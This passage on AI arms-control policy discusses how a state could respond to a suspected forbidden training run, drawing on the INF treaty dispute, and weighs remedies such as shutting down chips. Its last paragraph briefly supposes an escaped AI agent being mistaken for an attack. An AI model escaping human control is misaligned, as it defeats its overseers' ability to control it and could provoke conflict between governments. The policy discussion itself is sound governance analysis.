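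If the evidence pointed to a forbidden training run, the injured party would need a stronger response. It could withhold chips or equipment that the agreement had made available. It could also reserve chips for a run of the same size and wait 30 days before starting it, or start sooner if the other side refused to explain. The agreement should allow such preparation, because a country that has dismantled its ability to respond cannot deter violations. The injured party would also need to state its conditions for standing down, which would matter as much as the threat.

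Pressure of this kind does not always work. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty prohibited. It raised the matter in the treaty's commission, imposed sanctions on two Russian companies in 2017 and began research, which the treaty allowed, on a missile of its own. Russia denied the violation throughout, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Five years would be far too long for a dispute over AI, where a training run takes months, so each step in handling a dispute needs a deadline.

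The remedy is also harder to define for AI than for missiles. A country can destroy a missile in front of inspectors, but nobody can easily prove that every copy of a model is gone. The two sides might have to agree on a different remedy, such as shutting down the chips involved for a year or allowing the injured party one additional training run. An additional run would restore the balance between them but also create a second dangerous model, so shutting down chips is the better first choice.

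A party should keep the incident channel open even if it suspends everything else. The United States continued to notify Russia of missile launches under the separate 1988 agreement while it withheld information under New START. Two governments that suspect each other of secret training will be quicker to mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack, so they will have more need of a way to ask each other what happened.
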